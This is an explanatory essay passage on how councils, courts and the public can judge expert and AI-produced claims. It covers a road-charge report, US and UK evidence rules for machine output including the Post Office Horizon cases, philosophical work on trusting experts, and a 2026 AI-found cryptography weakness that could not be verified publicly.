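The road-charge report says that the charge would be fair to residents. To state the unchecked remainder, the clerk first finds out what standard the report used, then applies other standards that residents might reasonably hold. Suppose the checked figures give these results:

| Standard | What the charge would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who cause delays should pay for them | Everyone who drives in at busy times would pay | Fair |
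| Poorer drivers should not pay a larger share of their income than richer ones | Poorer drivers would pay 3%, richer ones 0.5% | Unfair |
| Poorer households as a group should gain | Most own no car and would get faster buses | Fair |
| Most car commuters should gain | 80% would lose | Unfair |

The council now knows that the report's verdict depends on which standard of "fair" it uses. It would be a mistake to call two results on each side a draw, since anyone could add more standards to the list.

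The clerk can also work out how strongly someone would have to hold a value for the verdict to change. Suppose the charge would cost poorer drivers £2 million a year and benefit everyone else by £6 million. If the council counts each pound that poorer drivers lose as w pounds, the net benefit in millions is 6 − 2w, which is positive only when w is below 3. The data can't determine what w should be, but a councillor without an exact number in mind may still be sure whether it is above or below 3.

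A useful note to the council would be short and specific:

> The report calls the charge fair because drivers who cause delays would pay for them. We confirmed who would pay and how much, but no further research would confirm that this is the right standard. If you think poorer drivers should not pay a larger share of their income than richer ones, the charge is unfair on the same figures. We also could not check the report's assumption that the charge will have no effect on jobs in the centre after twenty years.

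The note separates the choice of a standard, which belongs to the councillors, from the forecast about jobs, whose answer will come too late for the vote. It also states what the report assumed in each case. A general warning that "some uncertainties remain" would do neither, and councillors could reasonably ignore it. Weinberg thought that separating questions this way was the scientist's most important duty in such debates, and complained that neither side in the dispute over low-dose radiation would admit that the question was unresolvable.

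The council may also be able to make an unanswerable question matter less. Engineers never established how much harm 170 millirem a year would do, but they learned to build reactors that released a hundredth of that or less, and regulators began lowering the limit. The council could likewise refund the charge to poorer drivers, which would remove the second objection in the table without requiring agreement on what fairness means. The clerk would then have to check what the refunds would cost and how many people would claim them.

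## What courts demand of expert and machine evidence

For more than a century, courts have had to decide cases using expert opinions that judges and jurors may be unable to assess directly. Jurors who know no chemistry may have to rely on a chemist's opinion, and the judge who admits it may know no chemistry either. American courts first asked whether other specialists accepted the expert's method. Later, federal courts and many state courts required judges to examine the method's reliability themselves.

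### From acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed, holding that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field before evidence from it can be admitted. A judge can apply this rule without understanding the technique, by finding out what specialists think of it. But the rule keeps out good methods that are new, and it lets in bad methods if everyone who practises them believes in them.

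The Supreme Court replaced the "general acceptance" test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies. The Court told judges to decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and suggested five things to consider, none of them decisive alone. A council could ask similar questions about the road-charge forecast.

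| What the judge considers | The same question about the forecast |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Has anyone compared the AI's earlier forecasts with later traffic counts? |
| Have other specialists reviewed it in print? | Have transport economists published assessments of it? |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | How often was it wrong by more than five percentage points? |
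| Do any standards control its use? | Did the supplier fix the data and instructions in advance? |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Do transport economists rely on such forecasts? |

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended judges' duty to experts who are not scientists. A tyre specialist had blamed a fatal crash on a manufacturing defect, relying mainly on how the burst tyre looked and felt. The Court let the trial judge exclude this opinion because long experience does not by itself show that a particular inference is sound.

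Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. Whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it is based on enough facts or data, that the methods are reliable and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Some states still use versions of the Frye test.

### Admitting evidence and believing it

A jury may reject an expert's opinion even after a judge admits it. Under Rule 702, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to consider, so experts for both sides can be admitted and still contradict each other. The jury then decides which conclusion to believe. Each side can cross-examine the other's expert, call its own and point out gaps in the data.

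Judges have sometimes used this division to avoid the first decision. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts and litigants treated Rule 702's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. The 2023 amendment therefore wrote the standard of proof into the rule. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert meets every requirement before the jury hears the opinion.

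A council, like a court, needs to decide both whether to admit an analysis and how far to trust it. The clerk might reasonably let the AI's regression into the debate because its method is sound and its code runs, while councillors remain free to think a rival estimate is better. A supplier who advertised that a court or council had "accepted" its analysis would be blurring these two decisions.

### How well judges have kept the gate

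Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a study published in 2001. Most judges supported the role that Daubert gave them, but only 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether someone could prove a claim wrong) and only 4% of error rates, both of which Daubert asked them to consider. They did much better on the two considerations that rely on other people's opinions, peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%). The judges answered without lawyers or experts to explain the terms, so they may do better in a real hearing, and the survey is now 25 years old.

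In a 2016 report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined forensic methods that judges had been allowing as evidence for matching crime-scene traces to suspects. The council asked whether studies had shown that examiners using a method reach accurate and repeatable results, at a known error rate, on samples like those in real cases. The best test gives many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and measures how often the examiners are wrong without anyone needing to understand how they reach their conclusions.

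Fingerprint comparison passed the advisers' review, but with more errors than jurors might expect. In an FBI study, examiners declared a false match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons between prints from different people, or about one in 600. Six errors are too few to fix the rate precisely, so the advisers also gave an upper limit of one in 306. A smaller study had an upper limit of one in 18. The advisers found only one properly designed study of matching bullets to guns, with an upper limit of one in 46, and thought one study was not enough to establish the method. Bite-mark comparison, which courts had admitted for decades, failed badly because examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

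Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how the method is used. A false-match rate of one in 306 may be tolerable when examiners compare a print with that of one suspect. At that rate, if they compared it with the prints of 10,000 innocent people, they would get about 33 false matches.

Prosecutors objected that the advisers' standard for which studies counted was too strict, and the Justice Department declined to adopt their recommendations on admissibility. Many judges kept admitting methods the report had criticised, often because earlier courts had admitted them. This is a weakness of relying on precedent for scientific questions, because the earlier court may have had no error rates to consider.

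### The right to read the code

Some forensic conclusions come from software that only its owner can inspect. When a sample contains several people's DNA, programs estimate how much more likely the mixture would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use one such program, TrueAllele, against Corey Pickett, who was accused of murder. His lawyers asked for its source code so their own experts could look for mistakes.

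The developer replied that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. It also said that reading the roughly 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. The appeals court still required the prosecution to provide the code, under a confidentiality order, before the trial judge decided whether the program was reliable enough.

The dispute is about whether testing a program can replace reading its code. Validation studies can show how often a program is wrong on the kinds of samples researchers tried, but they may miss a fault that appears only with an unusual mixture, and the developer may have helped run them. Reading the code can reveal such a fault, though a reviewer can also miss it, so a court that can get both the code and independent tests has little reason to choose between them. In 2016, for example, a federal judge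 in New York ordered the release of the code for another DNA program, and the defence's expert found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations without notifying the user.

### The Post Office and its computers

The worst recent failure involved an ordinary accounting system. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from the people who ran the branches and often prosecuted them. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or businesses.

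Until 2000, English law required anyone who offered a computer record as evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement because it seemed impractical for ordinary records. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption saves time when both sides can examine the machine. But a branch manager who wanted to challenge Horizon needed its error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

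The Horizon system was properly examined only after 555 claimants brought a civil case. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could make money appear to be missing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon and had failed to investigate or disclose them. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

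In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. Restoring the old requirement would make prosecutors repeatedly prove that ordinary devices work. A better rule might depend on how complicated the system is and who holds its records, so that the owner of a large accounting system would have to disclose its known faults before relying on it.

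In England, a judge has also instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, following a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). An American case shows why such transparency matters. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, from CBS News, reports that victims of a factory explosion in Texas sued the manufacturer 3M and claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of a report by 3M's expert. One of the expert's prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

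### A proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when there is no expert, for example when a police officer runs a facial-recognition program and prints the result without knowing how the program works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such cases and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposed rule, "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

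The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Of these, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 called for changes, and 27 opposed it.

- Many thought that "machine-generated" was too broad, and that an exception for "simple scientific instruments" was too vague.
- Some feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from a free-market legal group, argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony.
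- Others wanted separate standards for machines. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objects that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms.
- The Justice Department and others thought the rule premature, because they saw few litigants offering AI evidence without an expert.

Federal criminal defense lawyers disagreed with the last point. They said such evidence was already arriving, and gave the example of phone data. Software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but software that infers from them who a suspect's main associates are is doing an expert's work. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for a similar reason.

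In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to study a new draft instead. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" and has four main terms:

1. The evidence must pass the same four tests as an expert's opinion under Rule 702.
2. The party offering it must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
3. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
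4. The other side must get reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether its records allow someone to reproduce the result. They should also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can access the system. If nobody can explain how it reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

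Under the draft, an expert could still satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury, leaving jurors with machine output that nobody can cross-examine. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that campaigns on civil court rules, asks whether that warning is enough to test the evidence. The committee had considered requiring an expert at trial in every case, but this would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702.

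### The October symposium and after

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 to hear from technologists and lawyers about Rule 707 and a second draft rule, 901(c). The second draft covers deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI. Under it, a party that claims a recording is fake would first have to give some evidence for that claim. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is probably genuine.

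Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that a lawyer from OpenAI told the meeting she did not expect that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. In a survey earlier in the year, only 15 of 931 federal judges said that someone had challenged evidence before them as a deepfake, but the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. One judge mentioned a case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to charges against another person, which prosecutors later dropped, though nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

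Rule 707 was still not in force in November. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. AI changes quickly, so the delay may spare the courts a rule that is out of date when it arrives. But until a rule takes effect, a judge can admit some AI conclusions without any of the scrutiny that a human expert would face.

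### Witness, process or hearsay

Legal scholars disagree about what kind of evidence a machine's conclusion is, and its classification affects how the opposing party should be able to challenge it.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine can mislead a jury in some of the ways a witness can. Its designers may have built in a bias, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse the facts wrongly. Roth therefore wanted the opposing party to have tools like those used against witnesses, such as access to the system before trial and a chance to show that it had given inconsistent answers. At the May meeting, Roth supported the new draft of Rule 707 and called it untenable to admit a program's analysis through a witness who can't explain it.

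Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn, in *Beyond the Witness* (2019), thought the law relies too heavily on witnesses. Much modern evidence comes from a process, such as a laboratory routine or a computer program, and cross-examining the person who ran it reveals little about the process itself. But people can run a process again, which they can't do with a witness's memory of a crime. Cheng and Nunn would give opponents the information and access they need to test the process themselves. This fits the Post Office cases, where questioning an investigator in court was no substitute for Horizon's error records.

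Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University proposes extending the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them outside court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No current rule squarely forbids this testimony. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer normally could not repeat ChatGPT's answer, though exceptions would allow some AI statements.

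The advisory committee had seen hearsay as a poor fit. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin's proposal would still work well for casual uses of chatbots, where the risk is that jurors will hear an impressive answer that has no support. It seems less suited to a carefully validated program, where the important question is how often the program is wrong. Cheng and Nunn's approach is more useful for answering that question, provided that the other side can afford the testing.

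### What a council can borrow

Four courtroom requirements, including a known error rate, would work for public claims with little change. Suppose the supplier of the road-charge report shows that 2 of its 20 earlier traffic forecasts were wrong by more than five points. The observed error rate is 10%, but with so few forecasts the true rate could be as high as about 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The council should ask for the upper limit too, as the President's advisers did for fingerprint evidence.

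The system should also have been validated for the use at hand. A good record of forecasting bus journeys, or traffic in much larger cities, is weak evidence that it can predict how this city's drivers will respond to a charge.

Notice also matters, because if residents first see the report on the night of the vote, no one outside the council can challenge it. The council could refuse to rely on any decisive claim that has been public for less than, say, six weeks. It would then have to delay next month's vote.

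Finally, people affected by the decision should have a right to test the AI's answer. A reproducibility package lets them rerun the regression, but they may also want to ask the AI their own questions and see whether its answer changes. The contract should guarantee this access and let them publish what they find. To keep the work manageable, the council could borrow from the deepfake draft and require challengers to give a specific reason for doubt before the clerk has to investigate.

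Other parts of a trial are harder to copy. A court usually has two opposing parties, and each has a strong reason to look for the other's mistakes and the legal power to demand documents. A road charge may have well-funded opponents among businesses in the centre but none among people who might move to the city later. The council can pay someone to argue for a neglected group, but that person will seldom have a litigant's powers. Even in court, the Post Office's opponents did not get vital records for years.

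A council also has no judge to keep unreliable evidence from the people who decide. The clerk can label an AI's forecast as unsound, but councillors will have read it before anyone shows that it is, and newspapers may already have printed it.

Trials also have to end, and if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced when they do, the burden of proof determines who loses. No similar rule settles a public argument, and people may go on repeating a false claim about the road charge for years. But the council can change its mind more easily than a court. If traffic has hardly fallen after a year, it can end the charge at its next meeting, whereas many of the people convicted on Horizon's figures waited more than a decade for a court to clear them.

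## What expert checks give people who cannot check

A contract can give residents the right to rerun the road-charge regression, but hardly any of them will. Most will read in a newspaper that experts checked the report, or only that they could have. Whether that is a good reason to believe the report depends on who checked it and what they would have done if they had found a mistake.

### Borrowing someone else's reasons

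Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence that it is true, as long as they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has the evidence. For example, a resident who knows nothing about regressions may know that a qualified statistician spent two weeks rerunning this one. The resident's reasons are then based on the statistician's training and effort rather than on evidence about traffic.

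These borrowed reasons depend entirely on the statistician's, so the case for the charge doesn't get stronger when the resident hears about it. A chain of people who rely on one another also has to end with someone who examined the evidence. If a newspaper relies on a councillor, who relies on the clerk, who relies on a statistician who never ran the code, the newspaper's readers have been let down, however honest everyone else was.

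The resident could ask other statisticians whether this one is any good. Hardwig thought that this only extends the dependence, because the resident now has to trust the others. Learning statistics would let the resident check this report, but nobody can do the same for every subject, and people who tried would end up with crude and untested opinions. Experts have the same problem outside their own specialities. Hardwig's examples include a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

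Hardwig concluded that laypeople can't rationally refuse to defer to people they accept as experts. His conclusion doesn't help much when experts disagree, or when laypeople can't tell who the experts are. Hardwig acknowledged both problems but did not try to solve them.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that such trust need not be blind. Suppose someone in a parked car with closed eyes hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe the stranger, until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded. Learning about a speaker can strengthen or destroy people's reasons for believing the speaker.

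Choosing between two experts who contradict each other is hard for a novice, and many judges and jurors have to do it. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence a novice might use. The table applies them to a resident who hears one economist defend the road-charge report and another attack it.

| Evidence | What the resident can look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Who answers the other's objections | A fluent speaker may be wrong |
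| Agreement | How many other economists take each side | They may be repeating one another |
| Other experts' appraisals | Degrees, posts and reputation | The resident has to trust the appraisers |
| Interests | Who pays each economist | Both may have something to gain |
| Track record | How earlier forecasts turned out | The earlier forecasts may have been easy |

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens when an astronomer said it would.

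Agreement among experts is the most disputed. Suppose ten professors endorse the report after reading the statistician's summary. Goldman holds that their support adds nothing if they would have endorsed any conclusion the statistician reached. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold. It can fail, for instance, if the professors choose carefully whom to follow. If they would have ignored a less competent statistician, their endorsement is some evidence that this one is competent, but not a second check of the regression.

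A more serious objection is that using these clues well takes some expertise. The resident has to understand an objection about tram lines to know whether an economist has answered it or only sounded confident. In the political persuasion experiments described earlier, listeners hardly noticed false claims, which suggests that many people would get this wrong.

Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Her criteria require very little understanding of the subject. A layperson should first check how close someone's training and current research are to the question, then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations taken out of context. A responsible expert also submits work to other specialists and doesn't keep repeating claims that they have refuted. Finally, the layperson should check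 whether the people who pass these tests agree. Anderson argued that anyone with a basic education and access to the web could apply the criteria to climate change and reach the right answer. On this view, many people reject climate science because of the news they see and the people they spend time with, not because the experts are hard to identify.

Climate change is a favourable example, because researchers had worked on it for decades and largely agreed. Nobody has had time to form a consensus on an AI report that came out last month. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) also discusses cases where relying on consensus fails.

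The signs of expertise can also be faked. In 2009 the publisher Elsevier admitted that its Australian office had produced several publications for drug companies that looked like medical journals and did not properly disclose who had paid for them. They could have fooled a careful reader who followed Anderson's advice and looked for work in journals.

### When silence is evidence

Residents often have even less to go on than two quarrelling experts. They know that the council published the data and code, and that nobody has reported a problem. For this to be a good reason to trust the report, four things have to be true:

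1. Somebody actually checked it.
2. The checker was competent, and independent of the people who wanted the report to be right.
3. The checker would have published a failure.
4. Residents can find out that the first three conditions hold, and would have heard about a failure.

People often assume the first condition holds when a document is open to everyone. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords from the memory of servers running OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, and much of the internet depended on it, but nobody reported the bug for about two years.

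Some invented numbers show how much each condition matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the road-charge report has a serious flaw. There is a 30% chance that anyone checks it, a checker has a 70% chance of finding the flaw, and a checker who finds it has an 80% chance of publishing. Assume also that nobody ever reports a flaw in a sound report. If the flaw exists, the chance that it becomes public is

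0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168.

Out of 1,000 such reports, 200 would have a serious flaw, and checkers would expose about 34 of those. That leaves 966 reports that nobody has criticised, of which 166 are flawed. A report that nobody has criticised therefore still has about a 17% chance of a serious flaw, only slightly below the original 20%.

Now suppose the council commissions a check that finds and publishes 90% of serious flaws. If the checker reports no problem, the chance of a serious flaw falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. The table shows what happens when only some of the conditions improve.

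| Situation | Chance that a flaw becomes public | Chance of a flaw if no problem is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may check | 17% | 17% |
| Anyone may check, and checkers publish every flaw they find | 21% | 16% |
| Anyone may check, and checkers never miss a flaw | 24% | 16% |
| Somebody certainly checks, but is no better than before | 56% | 10% |
| Commissioned check | 90% | 2.4% |
| Commissioned check, but the supplier can suppress half of the failures | 45% | 12% |

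With these numbers, making sure somebody checks helps far more than finding better volunteers. The last row shows why the checker's contract should guarantee the right to publish. Without that guarantee, the supplier could still truthfully advertise that independent experts had examined the report and published no objection.

A second commissioned check, equally good and fully independent, would lower the chance of a flaw from 2.4% to about 0.25%. A second expert who only read the first one's findings would leave it at 2.4%. Residents who read the headline "Two experts agree" can't tell which of these happened, so the council should publish what each expert did as well as what each concluded. Where the law requires election audits and publication of their results, voters at least know that somebody checked.

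### Does openness make people trust research more?

Experiments on openness usually measure how much people trust research, not how much reason they have to trust it, and the two can easily differ. For example, if a council announces that its data are public, residents may trust the report more even if nobody ever downloads the data.

*Open science and public trust in science* (2022), by Tom Rosman and colleagues, reported a survey of 504 people in Germany and an experiment with another 588. In both studies, sharing materials, data and code increased trust, though the experiment's results were less consistent. Openness did not measurably offset people's distrust of privately funded research. A company that sells AI reports may therefore gain less trust than it hopes by publishing its code.

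Some extra trust in open research is reasonable, because results reproduced much more often in the large project described earlier when papers shared their data and code. But the experiments by Rosman and colleagues can't show whether people trusted the right studies. Testing that would require showing people open studies, some sound and some with known flaws, and measuring whether openness helps people tell them apart.

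In a 2020 experiment by Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme, 484 participants rated a study as more credible when they learned that a replication had succeeded, and as less credible when it had failed. Whether the original laboratory or a different one had done the replication made no meaningful difference to their ratings. A laboratory can repeat its own mistake, so participants seem to have given too little weight to independence.

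Bad news about a field appears to do lasting damage to people's trust in it. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found that learning about psychology's low replication rate reduced people's trust in the field. Telling people about greater transparency, explaining why replications fail, and reporting that the replication rate had recovered did not significantly restore trust, although the studies could have missed small effects. The initial fall in trust may have been justified, since many findings had failed to replicate. It is harder to defend staying just as distrustful after learning that replication rates have improved.

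Wingen, Berkessel and Simone Dohle later tested whether people notice that nobody has checked a study. In *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), non-scientists found preprints (papers released before peer review) as credible as articles in peer-reviewed journals. They found preprints less credible after reading a short explanation of peer review. A council could similarly use a sentence or two on the cover of the road-charge report to explain who checked it and what they did not check.

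### When transparency misleads

The philosopher Stephen John argued in a 2018 paper, *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, that openness can lead laypeople away from the truth. Many people have a false picture of how good science works. They may imagine, for example, that scientists never use their own judgement or argue about how to present a result. When people learn through such openness that scientists do these things, they may stop trusting reliable work.

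John's main example is the 2009 release of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one email, a scientist mentioned using a "trick" in a graph, which many readers took as a confession of fraud. Later inquiries found no dishonesty, although one judged the graph misleading without an explanation and criticised the scientists for not being open enough.

The same thing could happen to the council. Suppose it publishes all 240 specifications of the regression, as it should, and 75% of the accepted ones do not support the charge. A resident who believes there is only one correct way to analyse data may conclude that somebody fiddled the figures. This resident would have more trust in an ordinary report that presented one regression and hid the rest, even though it would deserve less.

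John is right that disclosure alone may mislead, but that is a weak reason for secrecy. Residents can't tell an organisation that hides normal arguments from one that hides fraud, and if the material leaks later, both will look guilty. It seems better to publish the material with an explanation. The research on preprints suggests that a short explanation can work, but the research on failed replications suggests an explanation may come too late once people have lost trust.

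### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the public has to judge a discovery that almost nobody can examine.

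Between the two announcements, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Many people confused this discovery with one that Anthropic had published on 30 November and that outsiders could examine, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. A layperson has good reason to believe them, because they had the paper and any cryptographer who disagreed was free to say so.

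The secret discovery meets fewer of the conditions. The people who have seen it are competent, but it is unclear how many of them checked it independently. The British agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin reports nothing about how the agency tested it. The Americans assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", so the two companies and two governments may amount to fewer than four separate checks.

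The third condition fails almost completely. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and notes that academic cryptographers have said little. If an insider thought the finding was wrong or exaggerated, the public would probably not hear about it. In the worked example, this would lower the chance of publication from 80% to nearly zero, so silence would barely change the probability of a flaw.

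Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The lack of public evidence did little to rule out a serious discovery, because outside experts had nothing to examine.

A member of the public can still reasonably believe that the weakness exists. Confirming an attack is usually much easier than finding one, so specialists at the agencies could probably tell whether this one works. Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. The two companies have a motive to make their models look powerful, but the British agency doesn't share it and would embarrass itself by confirming a mistake.

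The reassurance that there is no immediate threat deserves less confidence than the confirmation of the weakness, because an agency can confirm a weakness by examining one attack but has to know what criminals and hostile governments can do before it can rule out a threat. Officials also had a reason to calm people down whatever the truth was, since cryptocurrency prices had plunged that week. The agencies' actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Britain kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately.

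The public has little basis for judging which algorithms are affected. Soghoian collects several clues, including Valsorda's inference about 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier also said a reliable source had told him that P-256, the curve whose seed Claude traced, was broken. Laypeople can't question the source, and they may misunderstand "broken", which cryptographers often use when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack would still take far too long to be practical.

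### Proving a secret result

A company can sometimes keep a method secret and still let outsiders check the result. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could prove that they know two numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In March 2026 Google used such a proof for a claim about cryptography. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, the computer's basic units of information. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that experts had previously estimated that at least 20 times as many would be needed. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company wanted to let others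 verify the claim without giving attackers instructions.

The proof covered one essential part of the calculation. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a program that tested Google's secret circuit, a list of basic operations for the computer, on about 9,000 random inputs. The proof was meant to show that the circuit had the stated size and had passed the tests.

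Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security firm exploited mistakes in the first version of Google's testing program to produce a valid-looking proof of a false claim. Google corrected the program, and the firm said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. This gives a layperson reason to trust the corrected proof more than the original, because competent outsiders had looked for faults and published what they found.

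Such a proof hides the method but has to reveal the result. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have given the public a useful proof in December without revealing which algorithms they had weakened and by how much, which they were also keeping secret.

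## Acting on a verified conclusion that nobody understands

Suppose the AI recommends a more complicated road charge than the council had in mind. Each of the twelve charging points would have its own price for every hour of the week, making 2,016 prices in total. Entering by the north bridge on a Tuesday would cost £4.10 at 8 a.m. and 60p at 9 a.m. Outsiders have rerun the analysis, and other defensible analyses agree with it. In three other cities that let the AI set prices this way, delays fell as it had predicted. A proof checker has confirmed that no other set of prices would cut delays further in the AI's traffic model.

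Nobody can explain why these prices work. If a councillor asks why crossing the bridge costs so much on Tuesdays, the only answer is that any other price would increase total delays. This goes further than ordinary reliance on experts, who can usually explain their reasoning at least to one another.

### Reasons, appeals and responsibility

A commuter who has to cross the bridge at 8 a.m. could complain that nobody has given a reason for the £4.10 price, and that there is no way to contest it, because an official who doesn't know why it is £4.10 can't judge an argument that it should be £3. The councillors who voted for the price also can't answer for it if all they can say is that the AI recommended it.

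These complaints need different remedies. A king could explain every decree and still refuse all appeals. A council that can't explain any of its prices could still let an independent panel grant exemptions. Councillors could also take responsibility for prices they don't understand, for example by promising to resign if delays get worse.

### What governments owe the people they govern

Philosophers distinguish a government's legitimacy from its authority. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch explains that the philosopher David Estlund calls a state legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. A state has authority if its commands can create moral duties. For the road charge, legitimacy concerns whether the council may fine a driver who doesn't pay, and authority concerns whether the driver has a duty to pay.

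John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that when citizens settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they owe one another public reasons, which people with different religions and philosophies could all reasonably accept. He allowed uncontroversial scientific findings but excluded elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. A road charge is probably not basic enough for this rule to apply. If it were, "these prices reduce delays the most" might count as a public reason, since anyone can understand it and both sides could accept the checks behind it, but the council still couldn't explain why the charge should be £4.10 in particular.

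Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that even if political questions have right answers and some people know them better than others, that knowledge doesn't entitle those people to rule. Political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

Letting opponents check the AI's work for themselves weakens that disagreement but doesn't remove it. The checks show how well the prices reduce delays, but a resident can still reasonably deny that delays matter most. The AI only advises and an elected council votes, which also helps. But if councillors can't judge the advice and always follow it, their vote decides very little.

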